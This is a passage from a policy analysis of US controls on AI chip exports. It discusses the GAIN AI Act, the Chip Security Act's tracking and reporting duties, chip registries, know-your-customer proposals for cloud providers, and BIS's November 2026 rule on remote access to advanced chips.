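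So far, chip exports to China have been too small to affect a shortage much. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia said it expected to ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. It sold about $50 million of them that quarter, less than a thousandth of its $57 billion in revenue. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 sales to customers based in China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue.

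Nvidia's August 2026 forecast included no data center chip sales to China, and Nvidia still expected supply to fall short of demand. Ending those exports therefore could not close the gap.

Exports could still widen the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than 879,000 chips for China by November 2026. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $26 billion, roughly a quarter of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centers in the quarter that ended in October. Some of the approvals were for AMD chips, and many of the H200s may already have been built. But if Beijing let most of them in and Nvidia had to build them quickly, American customers would probably notice. For now, a priority rule would do more to protect against that possibility than to relieve the present shortage.

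### Who would get the chips?

Blocking an export doesn't automatically send chips to Americans. Under the GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal, an American buyer could claim H200s that a Chinese customer had ordered. But if the seller dropped the Chinese order and used the memory for B300s, the act would still allow it to sell the B300s to a customer in Germany or Malaysia.

The American Action Forum puts the American share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue at 47 percent. If the 4,900 extra B300s were divided in that proportion, about 2,300 would go to American buyers, and their wait would fall by three or four days rather than a week. China's share that year was 13 percent. If those sales had all gone to American buyers instead, American purchases would have risen by about 28 percent (13 ÷ 47). China's share of data center revenue is now below 1 percent, so American buyers could gain at most around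 2 percent, assuming their own share has stayed about the same. These are rough estimates, since revenue by country doesn't show where the chips run.

Most of the gain would go to large companies. The biggest cloud providers accounted for $60 billion of Nvidia's $108 billion in data center revenue in the latest quarter, according to Eastmoney. Nvidia said on its earnings call that it charges customers uniform prices and allocates capacity mainly by whether they have their sites ready and their funding in place. That makes sense if the aim is to get chips running quickly, but it puts a startup with neither at a disadvantage, however early it orders. The two GAIN AI bills would not change this, because they don't favor startups or universities over larger American buyers.

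Small buyers could still benefit indirectly, if cloud providers with more chips charged lower rents. For a startup that rents 100 H100s for 30 days, the rise on Ornn between August and September looks like this:

100 × 720 hours × $2.69 = $193,680

100 × 720 hours × $3.28 = $236,160

The startup pays about $42,000 more for the same work. A 2 percent increase in American supply would probably reduce that extra cost only slightly. The American Action Forum, which opposes the act, also argues that the problem for startups and universities is less a lack of chips than being unable to afford them. That seems right, although chips are expensive partly because they are scarce.

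Public computing programs help these users more directly. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers and teachers time on government supercomputers and on systems contributed by companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. The European Union's AI Factories offer startups and small companies time on publicly funded supercomputers. Such programs can choose users by need or by the quality of their projects, and the users don't have to buy chips at $30,000 each or find a building and a power connection for them.

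They cost public money, which a priority rule mostly doesn't. At the late November price, renting 1,000 B300s for a year would come to:

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $10.85 ≈ $95 million

That would give 120 research teams 100 chips each for a month. A government could probably negotiate a lower price for a full year, but it would have to wait like every other customer and would slightly lengthen the wait for others. A public program changes who gets computing power without adding to the supply, but it gives universities a much surer source than a right to bid for chips that were on their way to China.

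### The trade objections

CSIS argues that the GAIN AI Act addresses a shortage that does not exist and that it would do lasting damage to American chipmakers. These claims are hard to reconcile, because serious damage would come mainly in a real shortage. Without one, sellers would have little trouble certifying that they had no backlog, few Americans would claim the chips, and exports would go ahead after a few weeks' notice. Supporters say the act is not an export ban, but it would come closest to one when chips were scarcest, which is also when it would help American buyers most.

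CSIS also warns that licensing paperwork could slow deliveries to American customers. It gives no evidence, and the warning is hard to believe because a domestic sale doesn't need an export license. Delays for Chinese customers are certain, since the act requires a notice period. David Sacks, the White House adviser who lobbied against the act, said such delays were "a gift for Huawei", China's leading AI chip designer.

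Brookings expects sellers to get lower prices because they would have to announce pending deals, and foreign competitors could use those announcements in their own negotiations. It doesn't estimate the effect, and there is little reason to expect one in the 2026 market. Nvidia's price increases take effect early in 2027, and a company that can't fill its orders doesn't need to offer discounts. Its H200 sales to China also earned less than its average margin, so losing them would cost it less than losing the same revenue elsewhere. The objection would be stronger in a glut, when sellers need every customer, though few American buyers would then use their priority.

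The evidence for lost sales is better. AMD has more to lose than Nvidia, since China accounted for 24 percent of AMD's revenue in 2024 and 13 percent of Nvidia's. Huang put the Chinese market for data center chips at about $50 billion a year. The American Action Forum cites estimates that South Korean companies could take $21 billion in sales from American firms, European companies $15 billion and Taiwanese companies $14 billion. But those estimates assume that American firms retreat from international markets, whereas the act would restrict sales only to countries of concern.

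CSIS adds that lower foreign revenue would leave American companies with less to spend on research. This is plausible for a company that depends on China, but Nvidia's results don't support it. Its data center revenue grew 110 percent in the year to October 2026 with hardly any sales in China. In its latest quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion, so a lack of money isn't limiting its research.

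One supporter of the act, Brian McGrail, replied that Nvidia could use the same factories to make more Blackwell chips, a claim that a regulator could check. Another, Chris MacKenzie, whose group lobbied for the act, said people should take Nvidia's claims "with a grain of salt" because it had earlier denied that smugglers were getting its chips into China. The denial is a reason to ask Nvidia for records, but it is not evidence that exports delay American orders.

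The objection that restrictions help China's own chipmakers is the hardest to test. CSIS argues that Chinese companies are rapidly expanding production and will soon compete with American ones around the world. Brookings thinks that leaving the Chinese market would help build a global AI industry on foreign technology. They are right that Chinese customers who can't get American chips have more reason to buy Huawei's. But Beijing has been limiting H200 imports even though Washington approved them, and Nvidia blamed its weak H20 sales in 2025 partly on stronger competition in China. Chinese chipmakers have therefore been becoming more competitive without any American priority rule. The act might speed that up, but neither CSIS nor Brookings estimates by how much.

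## What chip makers must report about their sales

To tell whether American buyers are waiting for chips, a regulator needs to know who ordered what and when it arrived. American chip makers already send the government a lot of information about their sales, but almost all of it concerns exports rather than the domestic orders that priority rules are supposed to protect.

### Reports that companies already file

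Four existing duties apply to a company that designs and sells AI chips:

| Duty | What the company provides | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| License application | The buyer, any intermediaries and the end user; the chip's classification, quantity, value and intended use | Before exports that need a license | BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments |
| Export filing | The sender, recipient, destination, product code, quantity, value and any license number | Before each qualifying shipment leaves the United States | The Census Bureau, customs officers and BIS |
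| Record-keeping | Contracts, invoices, letters and shipping papers | Continuously, for five years | Nobody, unless officials ask |
| Industrial survey | Answers to whatever BIS asks, such as production, inventories and customers | Whenever BIS orders a survey | BIS, which may publish totals |

A license application describes a sale that the company hopes to make. Licenses usually last four years, and a company may ship fewer chips than BIS approved, or none. In 2026, for example, BIS's approvals for China far exceeded known deliveries. A regulator who relied on applications alone would badly overestimate exports. Applications also don't cover sales that need no license.

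Export filings are better evidence because they record actual shipments. Companies generally file electronically for goods worth more than $2,500, and for licensed goods of any value. But the requirement applies only to goods leaving the United States. A rack that goes to Texas produces no American export filing, and neither does one that goes directly from a server maker in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia.

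The record-keeping rule requires companies to keep their records for five years, normally counted from the export or from the latest onward transfer they know about. Investigators can use these records as evidence, but BIS sees them only if it asks, so it first needs some reason to be suspicious.

Of the four duties, only surveys can easily cover domestic sales. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to answer questions about the industries that support national defense. A company that willfully refuses risks the same maximum penalty as one that ignores a rated order. BIS could use this power to ask Nvidia for a list of every unfilled American order and its promised delivery date. Its 2021 request for data on the chip shortage, by contrast, was voluntary.

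Surveys can collect only what companies know. In January 2024 BIS began a survey on older types of chips to find out how much American industry relied on Chinese suppliers. About half of the companies could not tell whether their products contained Chinese chips. A survey also covers only a set period, and BIS has to design a new one for each subject. Like most of the Act, BIS's survey power lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

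Foundries must also report every quarter on chips they make for less established designers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, a House member has called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule meant to ensure that chipmakers check their customers. The description fits the foundry rule, which dates from January 2025. If the House member means this rule, BIS may be receiving less information than the rule requires.

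### The country quotas of January 2025

Sales reports would have mattered much more under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips without a quota, while countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal. Each of the remaining countries, well over a hundred of them, had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027. In H200s, that is:

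790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

A country that bought Nvidia's newer B300s, with a TPP of 60,000 each, would have used up its quota after about 13,200 chips. Countries could double their quota by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Large cloud companies could qualify for a separate approval that kept their chips from counting against the host country's quota.

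To enforce a country's quota, BIS would have had to add up every seller's sales to every buyer there. If it counted the chips it had licensed, chips that were never delivered would still use up part of the quota. Counting deliveries instead would require sellers to report again after shipping.

Small orders had a limit of their own. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s, without using any of its country's quota, and the seller needed only to notify BIS. Suppose a company in India bought 1,000 H200s from each of two distributors:

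2,000 × 15,832 = 31,664,000

Each distributor would see an order well below the limit, but together the orders exceed it. BIS could spot this because it would have both notifications. The only other party that could is the buyer, which would have an interest in getting the total wrong.

This system was never put into practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS said the rule burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The older export controls stayed in force, so sellers still needed licenses for some destinations, but BIS no longer had to keep a tally for most of the world.

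### The Chip Security Act

Even complete sales records wouldn't show where a chip is a year later. In December 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) pointed out that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials could reliably find out who held AI chips after export. CNAS gave this as one reason the controls applied to whole countries, regardless of what a buyer meant to do with the chips.

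For a long time Nvidia denied that chip diversion was a problem. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts two statements by Jensen Huang. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and described a supply chain with "sources of leakages".

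The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to come with a way to check that they have not gone to a forbidden destination. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Huizenga's office. The defense bill that House leaders released on December 8 includes "new requirements for businesses to track their chips", as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The defense bill was not yet law on December 9.

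The committee's text of March 2026 lays out how the system would work, although negotiators may have changed its deadlines since. It differs a good deal from the original, *Chip Security Act* (2025):

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for basic checks | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| What counts as a check | A mechanism on the chip that verifies its location | A software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism, including audits at the buyer's site |
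| What the company must report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, including signs of tampering |
| Deadline for studying stronger checks | One year | Two years |
| Requiring the stronger checks | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may, within two years of the study |

The change in the second row affected the bill most. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website replaced the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" security mechanisms with one that they be "secured by" them. Under the new wording, an inspector who counts the processors in a data center can secure a chip without any change to the chip itself. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply. *Chip Wall*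 (Shao 2026), a law journal note critical of the bill, describes it as a proposal for geolocation tracking, which fits the 2025 bill better than the committee's text. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods, so the act could impose anything from a demanding technical requirement to a new form for customers to sign.

The reporting duty, however, became stricter. Under the original bill, a company had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, so a company that never looked would have had little to report. Under the March text, a company must report if it cannot confirm that nothing is wrong. Suppose a seller exports 1,000 chips to a foreign data center and a later check accounts for only 990. The seller may not know what happened to the other ten, and the cause may be innocent, such as a broken server. The seller would have a reasonable time to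 verify or repair the mechanism, and would then have to report the ten chips to BIS.

The original duty also applied only to holders of an export license or other authorization. The March text applies to any covered chip that goes to a foreign country or moves within one, and leaves BIS to specify in a rule who must report. It doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, so BIS could know more about foreign data centers than about American ones.

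Section 6(c) of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every advanced chip exported. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, argues that the department should be required to keep this record because it would help with enforcement now and perhaps with verifying an international treaty later. This seems right for enforcement, since without a permanent record BIS would receive reports about missing chips but might not know how many chips each site was supposed to have.

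Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which doesn't rule out announcing them well in advance, and that the deadlines are too long. If the March deadlines survive and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the basic checks would be due in December 2027. The stronger checks might not arrive until about the end of 2030, if Commerce requires them at all. A later version that Huizenga offered as an amendment would have Commerce start its assessment the day the bill becomes law.

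### Whether chip makers can comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarizes an interview that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review that November. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

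Foster wants the bill to pass, and his memory of an unrecorded conversation is weak evidence on its own. But Nvidia's public conduct supports his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. A year later Nvidia began requiring cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use the tool to prove where their chips are, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia would hardly require this if it thought it was impossible.

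The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that checking location by software is "technically feasible to develop", and adds that working prototypes already run on the H100. Nvidia's statement is more cautious than the one Foster remembers, since a product that engineers could develop may still be years from working on every chip. The trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund replies that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it, which is fair, although a gradual rollout would partly meet both concerns.

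The March text makes it hard to argue that the requirement is infeasible. It limits the basic requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, and requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". If location signals didn't work, Commerce could use audits or attestations instead, which are tedious but feasible. The industry's better argument is that those methods may cost a lot and catch few smugglers.

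Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, and a system would verify the license before the chip could connect. This goes well beyond reporting, because the government could stop a chip from working by refusing the license.

### What investors can learn

In addition to the reports that go to officials, a listed company must publish some information about its customers for shareholders. Under the accounting standards that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American companies to follow, a company must disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue. It must state the amount and which part of its business earned it, but it need not name the customer. Companies under common control count as one customer.

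For the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia disclosed two such customers. Customer A provided 23 percent of its revenue and Customer B 16 percent, together about $18 billion. The disclosure showed investors how heavily Nvidia depended on two buyers, and reporters tried to identify them. That is difficult because these were direct customers, the companies that Nvidia invoices, which are often server makers or distributors. A server maker may be buying for several cloud providers, each of which may also buy through other server makers. A company could therefore receive a fifth of Nvidia's chips without appearing as a 10 percent customer.

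The threshold also rises as Nvidia grows. In the quarter that ended in October 2026 its revenue was $115.8 billion, so the threshold for that quarter was $11.58 billion. At $30,000 a chip:

$11,580,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 386,000 chips

A customer could have bought 380,000 chips in three months and stayed below the reporting threshold. Nvidia reports its sales to the largest cloud providers as one total, which doesn't show whether one of them got its chips before another.

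Figures by country have a similar weakness, so a regulator can't use investor disclosures to work out where chips are. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore because it sorted sales by where it sent the bill. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue, a difference that Nvidia explained.

On November 19, 2026, Democratic senators Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks and Republican senators John Kennedy and Mike Rounds introduced the AUDIT AI Act, which would require more disclosure. The bill would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on how companies disclose their AI spending and its risks, according to Faisal's *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (2026). Listed companies outside finance would have to identify the joint ventures and separate entities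 they use to finance AI projects. The SEC could also require these companies to disclose ownership stakes, debts, contractual commitments and major counterparties, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026).

The bill's targets include round-trip financing, in which a supplier helps pay for the data centers that buy its products. This is relevant to who gets chips first because Nvidia has invested in some of the firms waiting for them. With fuller disclosure, outsiders could at least see which customers Nvidia had helped finance, and on what terms.

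The bill doesn't cover order dates or deliveries, so the disclosures still wouldn't show whether those customers had received chips ahead of buyers who ordered earlier. Companies with significant exposure to AI would have to describe their dependence on a few providers of computing power, but this concerns the buyer's risk, not how the seller treats its customers. The bill also requires companies to disclose whether they have an AI governance policy and a board committee devoted to AI, which is unrelated to chip supply. The bill is at an early stage. It had no Senate bill number when Warner's group released it, and Warner said he would first try to pass legislation on AI safety.

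### Chip registries

Governments could track chips more directly with a registry. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international one in which each advanced chip has its own identifier and owners report any resale. Section 6(c) of the Chip Security Act would allow a national record of this kind, limited to exports. Governments keep similar registers of cars and aircraft, though car owners have a reason to register because driving an unregistered car is illegal and easy to spot.

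Suppose that a law required a chip designer to report all its sales every quarter, at home and abroad, and that one report looked like this:

| Direct buyer | Chip | Quantity | Delivered to | Declared end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker in Taiwan | B300 | 40,000 | Taiwan | American cloud provider |
| American cloud provider | B300 | 25,000 | Texas | The same provider |
| Distributor in Singapore | H200 | 6,000 | Malaysia | Malaysian cloud company |
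| American university | H200 | 100 | Ohio | The same university |

A regulator could learn a good deal from these four lines. One cloud provider is due to receive 65,000 of the 71,100 chips, or 91 percent, although it bought fewer than half of them directly. Nvidia's disclosures to investors would have hidden this. The Malaysian company is getting 8.4 percent of the chips but a much smaller share of the computing power, because the H200 is slower:

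65,000 × 60,000 + 6,100 × 15,832 ≈ 3,997 million TPP in all

6,000 × 15,832 ≈ 95 million TPP, or 2.4 percent

The regulator could also check whether the Malaysian order makes sense. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 6,000 of them need about 4.2 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. If the company's only data center has a two-megawatt connection, BIS has a good reason to ask where the rest of the chips are going.

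But most of the report is based on what customers told the designer. The largest delivery went to Taiwan, where the server maker will build the chips into racks. The report doesn't show whether the finished racks reach the American cloud provider or which country they end up in. That would take a second report, from the server maker. The report also doesn't show who rents the chips. The Malaysian cloud company could keep all 6,000 in its own building and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet.

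The registry would go further than the sales report by adding serial numbers and later transfers. If the Malaysian company sold 2,000 of its chips and reported the sale, the record would change. If it didn't report the sale, the record would still place 6,000 chips in its building, and would be wrong until somebody checked. Checking could be cheap, though. An inspector could pick ten serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. With a third of the chips gone, the chance that all ten were still there would be:

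(4,000 ÷ 6,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 percent

An afternoon's visit would therefore find the missing chips about 98% of the time. This is the strongest argument for a registry, and also for Rehman's view that inspections should come at short notice. But the inspector must be able to enter a building in another country, which neither a registry nor an American law can guarantee.

The report would be least useful for judging which customers had to wait. The university's 100 chips would appear as a completed delivery, whether they came on time or nine months late. A customer still waiting at the end of the quarter wouldn't appear. To measure a backlog, the regulator would need the date of each order, the promised delivery date and a list of unfilled orders. Officials trying to catch smugglers have no use for those, so a registry built for that purpose would probably leave them out.

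## What cloud providers must report about their customers

Sales reports and registries don't identify customers who rent chips over the internet. Suppose a Singapore company buys 4,000 H200s for its data center and rents them all to another Singapore company, whose parent is in Shenzhen. The seller's records would show an ordinary sale to Singapore, and the location checks in the Chip Security Act would confirm that the chips were still there, even though a model trained on them would belong to a Chinese company.

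Until November 2026, American export rules mostly allowed companies to supply computing capacity to foreign customers through the cloud. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that export controls did not cover this service, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS also took the view that a foreign customer who used a program on an American server, but couldn't download it, had not received an export.

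The rules for buying chips were much stricter than those for renting them. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a legal note from June, the license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company still applied in third countries. The Shenzhen company's subsidiary therefore needed U.S. government permission to own 4,000 H200s in Singapore but could usually rent the same chips without permission.

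In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Under its January 2026 rule, BIS also asks for a list of remote users, but only in applications to sell chips to China, so nobody has to file one for a data center in Singapore.

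### What a know-your-customer check involves

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities before opening an account. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Most later American proposals on cloud customers resemble theirs in some way.

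To check the Singapore customer, the provider would first collect its legal name, address, contact details and means of payment. It would compare these with the company register and other documents, then trace the owners until it reached the parent in Shenzhen. It would search government lists of barred companies for all of these names and ask why the customer wanted 4,000 chips. A small trading firm with no engineers would have trouble giving a believable answer. The provider would also have to repeat the check from time to time, because a customer's owners and computing work can change.

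Egan and Heim wanted these duties to apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust as technology changed. A student renting one chip for a weekend would be exempt. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need enough technical staff to run the scheme, and would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, because customers could otherwise avoid the checks by switching to a foreign provider.

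They also argued that renting chips gives a government finer control than selling them. Once a chip is sold, the seller can't easily get it back, but a cloud provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. On this view, it may be safer to let a Chinese company rent chips from a provider subject to US rules than to let it own them. The weakness is that a customer who has downloaded a finished model can keep it even if the provider cuts off access to prevent further training.

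An identity check shows a provider who signed the contract but not what the customer is computing, since customers usually keep their data and programs private. A careful customer could also divide its work among several providers, each of which would see a modest order. Only a government that received reports from all of them could add up the orders.

### The January 2024 proposal on customer identification

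The Commerce Department's first attempt was a proposed rule published on January 29, 2024, based on two presidential orders. On January 19, 2021, President Trump told the department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

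The proposal covered American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Each would have needed a written customer identification program, with procedures for deciding whether a customer was foreign and for verifying the identity of those who were. For foreign customers the provider would have collected:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
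- the internet addresses from which the customer used the service, with times

The provider would also have had to identify the people who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. It would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certified its program to the department every year. It would also have needed a procedure for refusing or closing the account of any customer it could not verify. Companies with a good program for preventing abuse of their services could have asked for an exemption from the identification rules.

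American providers would have had to make their foreign resellers run their own identification programs, and to drop any reseller that didn't fix serious problems. Without this requirement, a customer could have avoided the questions by renting American servers through a foreign reseller.

Training runs fell under a separate reporting duty. A provider that knew of a foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and end dates, and the customer's measures for protecting the model. A reseller would have reported to its American provider, which would have passed the report on.

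The proposal left the exact size of a "large" model for the department to set later. Biden's order had an interim definition: more than 10²⁶ operations of training, on a cluster in one data center capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. The Singapore customer would have been nowhere near it. If its cluster managed 40 percent of the H200's 16-bit speed in practice:

4,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

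10²⁶ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

Few companies would spend two years on one training run. The threshold was meant for the largest next-generation models, and a Chinese company could have trained a fairly capable model without triggering a report.

The department took comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024, but never issued a final rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which included the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs. His own 2021 order remained in effect, so the proposal's customer identification requirements still had a legal basis.

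### The September 2024 proposal on models and clusters

The second proposal came from BIS on September 11, 2024, and concerned American companies' own activities, not their customers'. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, the same law that lets it survey industry. A US person would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

| | Threshold |
|---|---|
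| Training an AI model | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster | More than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second |

Companies would have sent quarterly notices by the 15th of April, July, October and January. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered training plans, physical and computer security, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

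For H200s, counted at their faster 8-bit speed, the cluster threshold comes to:

10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 chips

A cloud provider with 60,000 H200s in one cluster would have had to report that it owned them. BIS would then have learned which American companies have the largest stocks of chips in the United States, information it still doesn't routinely get. But the provider would not have named the customers renting the machines unless BIS asked. A customer would have had to file its own notice only if it was a US person with a large enough training run.

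BIS took comments until October 11, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order three months later. The proposal lapsed with the order. BIS could still ask similar questions in an ordinary industrial survey.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule now in force, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a license where the 2024 proposals would have required a report. It controls who may rent chips by regulating their supply, so BIS can keep its view that cloud access is not in itself an export. The export is the delivery of the chip, which now needs a license if the supplier knows that the data center will rent certain customers more computing power than the rule allows.

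Those customers are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. The license requirement applies to data centers anywhere abroad that provide them with "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly. BIS decides on applications case by case. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, "significant" means a TPP of more than 12 million. In H200s and B300s, that is:

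12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

A data center therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H200 or its 201st B300. This threshold is far lower than those of 2024, which would not have covered a cluster with fewer than about 50,000 H200s. At the late November rental price, a Chinese company could still rent 200 B300s for about $19 million a year without anyone needing a license.

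An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings if the buildings are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping covered customers' computing separate from the rest. A customer could still rent just under 12 million TPP from each of five unconnected data centers. Training one large model that way would be difficult, since the sites would have to exchange data constantly and would start to look linked. Running a finished model would be easier, because separate sites can answer separate users. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, but the threshold does less to limit running them.

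It is also unclear how to count several customers in one building. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to access for "an entity" in one part of its explanation of the rule and for "companies" in another. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H200s, only their combined total exceeds the threshold. A cautious data center operator would count them together. Companies can raise the question in their comments to BIS.

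The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see. BIS considers them less of a security threat. But the exemption depends on what the customer runs, and the same chips can rank videos or train a language model. A data center relying on the exemption would need a way to detect a change in what the customer runs, which the customer's name and address would not reveal.

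### Five more countries

The second part of the rule depends on where the chips go, not who rents them. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores older license requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

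Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this license for the five countries. In exchange, the government requires monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster specify that the party that exports or transfers the chips must file them. For example, Nvidia must report chips it ships to Microsoft's data center in Malaysia, but Microsoft must report chips it already owns and brings in itself.

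The exemption covers only the license required because of the country. An American company in Singapore that rented 4,000 H200s to the Shenzhen company's subsidiary would still need the license required because of who the customer was.

### Who must do what

BIS requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. These checks cover ownership ties that don't trigger the license requirement. If Chinese investors hold 30 percent of a Singapore startup, the checks should reveal their stake, but the stake alone doesn't mean the startup needs a license, as long as its headquarters and ultimate parent are outside those places. The same applies to a company that has actually moved its headquarters and ultimate parent out of China.

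The duties divide roughly like this:

| Situation | Chip seller | Data center abroad |
|---|---|---|
| New chips will serve covered customers above the threshold | Needs a license to deliver if it knows of the plan | Must know who its customers are and who owns them |
| New chips are going to one of the five countries | Needs a license unless the buyer is American | Waits for the seller's license |
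| New chips are going to an American company in one of the five | Files the monthly reports | Files only if it ships the chips itself |
| Covered customers pass the threshold after delivery | No new duty for chips already delivered | Needs a license |
| Covered customers had passed it before the rule | Same | Needs a license within 90 days to continue |

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A seller that delivers 4,000 chips to a tiny company without asking who will use them can't defend itself by saying it didn't know. If the seller asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies, it probably hasn't broken the rule, though whoever lied has.

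The duties continue after delivery. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies when a data center changes what it does with its chips, whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain a small share of American parts, but that exemption does not apply here. BIS can impose these duties on a Singapore company because American export law also covers many advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

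In practice, BIS's leverage over a foreign company depends on the company wanting to buy more chips. A data center that keeps serving covered customers without a license faces "future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company planning to expand, especially when chips are scarce, but it would matter less to one that already had all the chips it needed.

The rule also amends the parts of the export regulations on special reports and record-keeping. But the regular report described in the rule's summary covers shipments to American companies, and doesn't list everyone who rents computing power in Malaysia. BIS will learn about Chinese renters mainly through license applications, so it will know most about the providers that follow the rule.

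### Dates and early effects

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, three days after BIS released it. Shipments already on their way get a conditional 30-day allowance, and data centers already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The public can comment until January 19. This is an "interim final rule", so it applies while BIS considers the comments and may still change.

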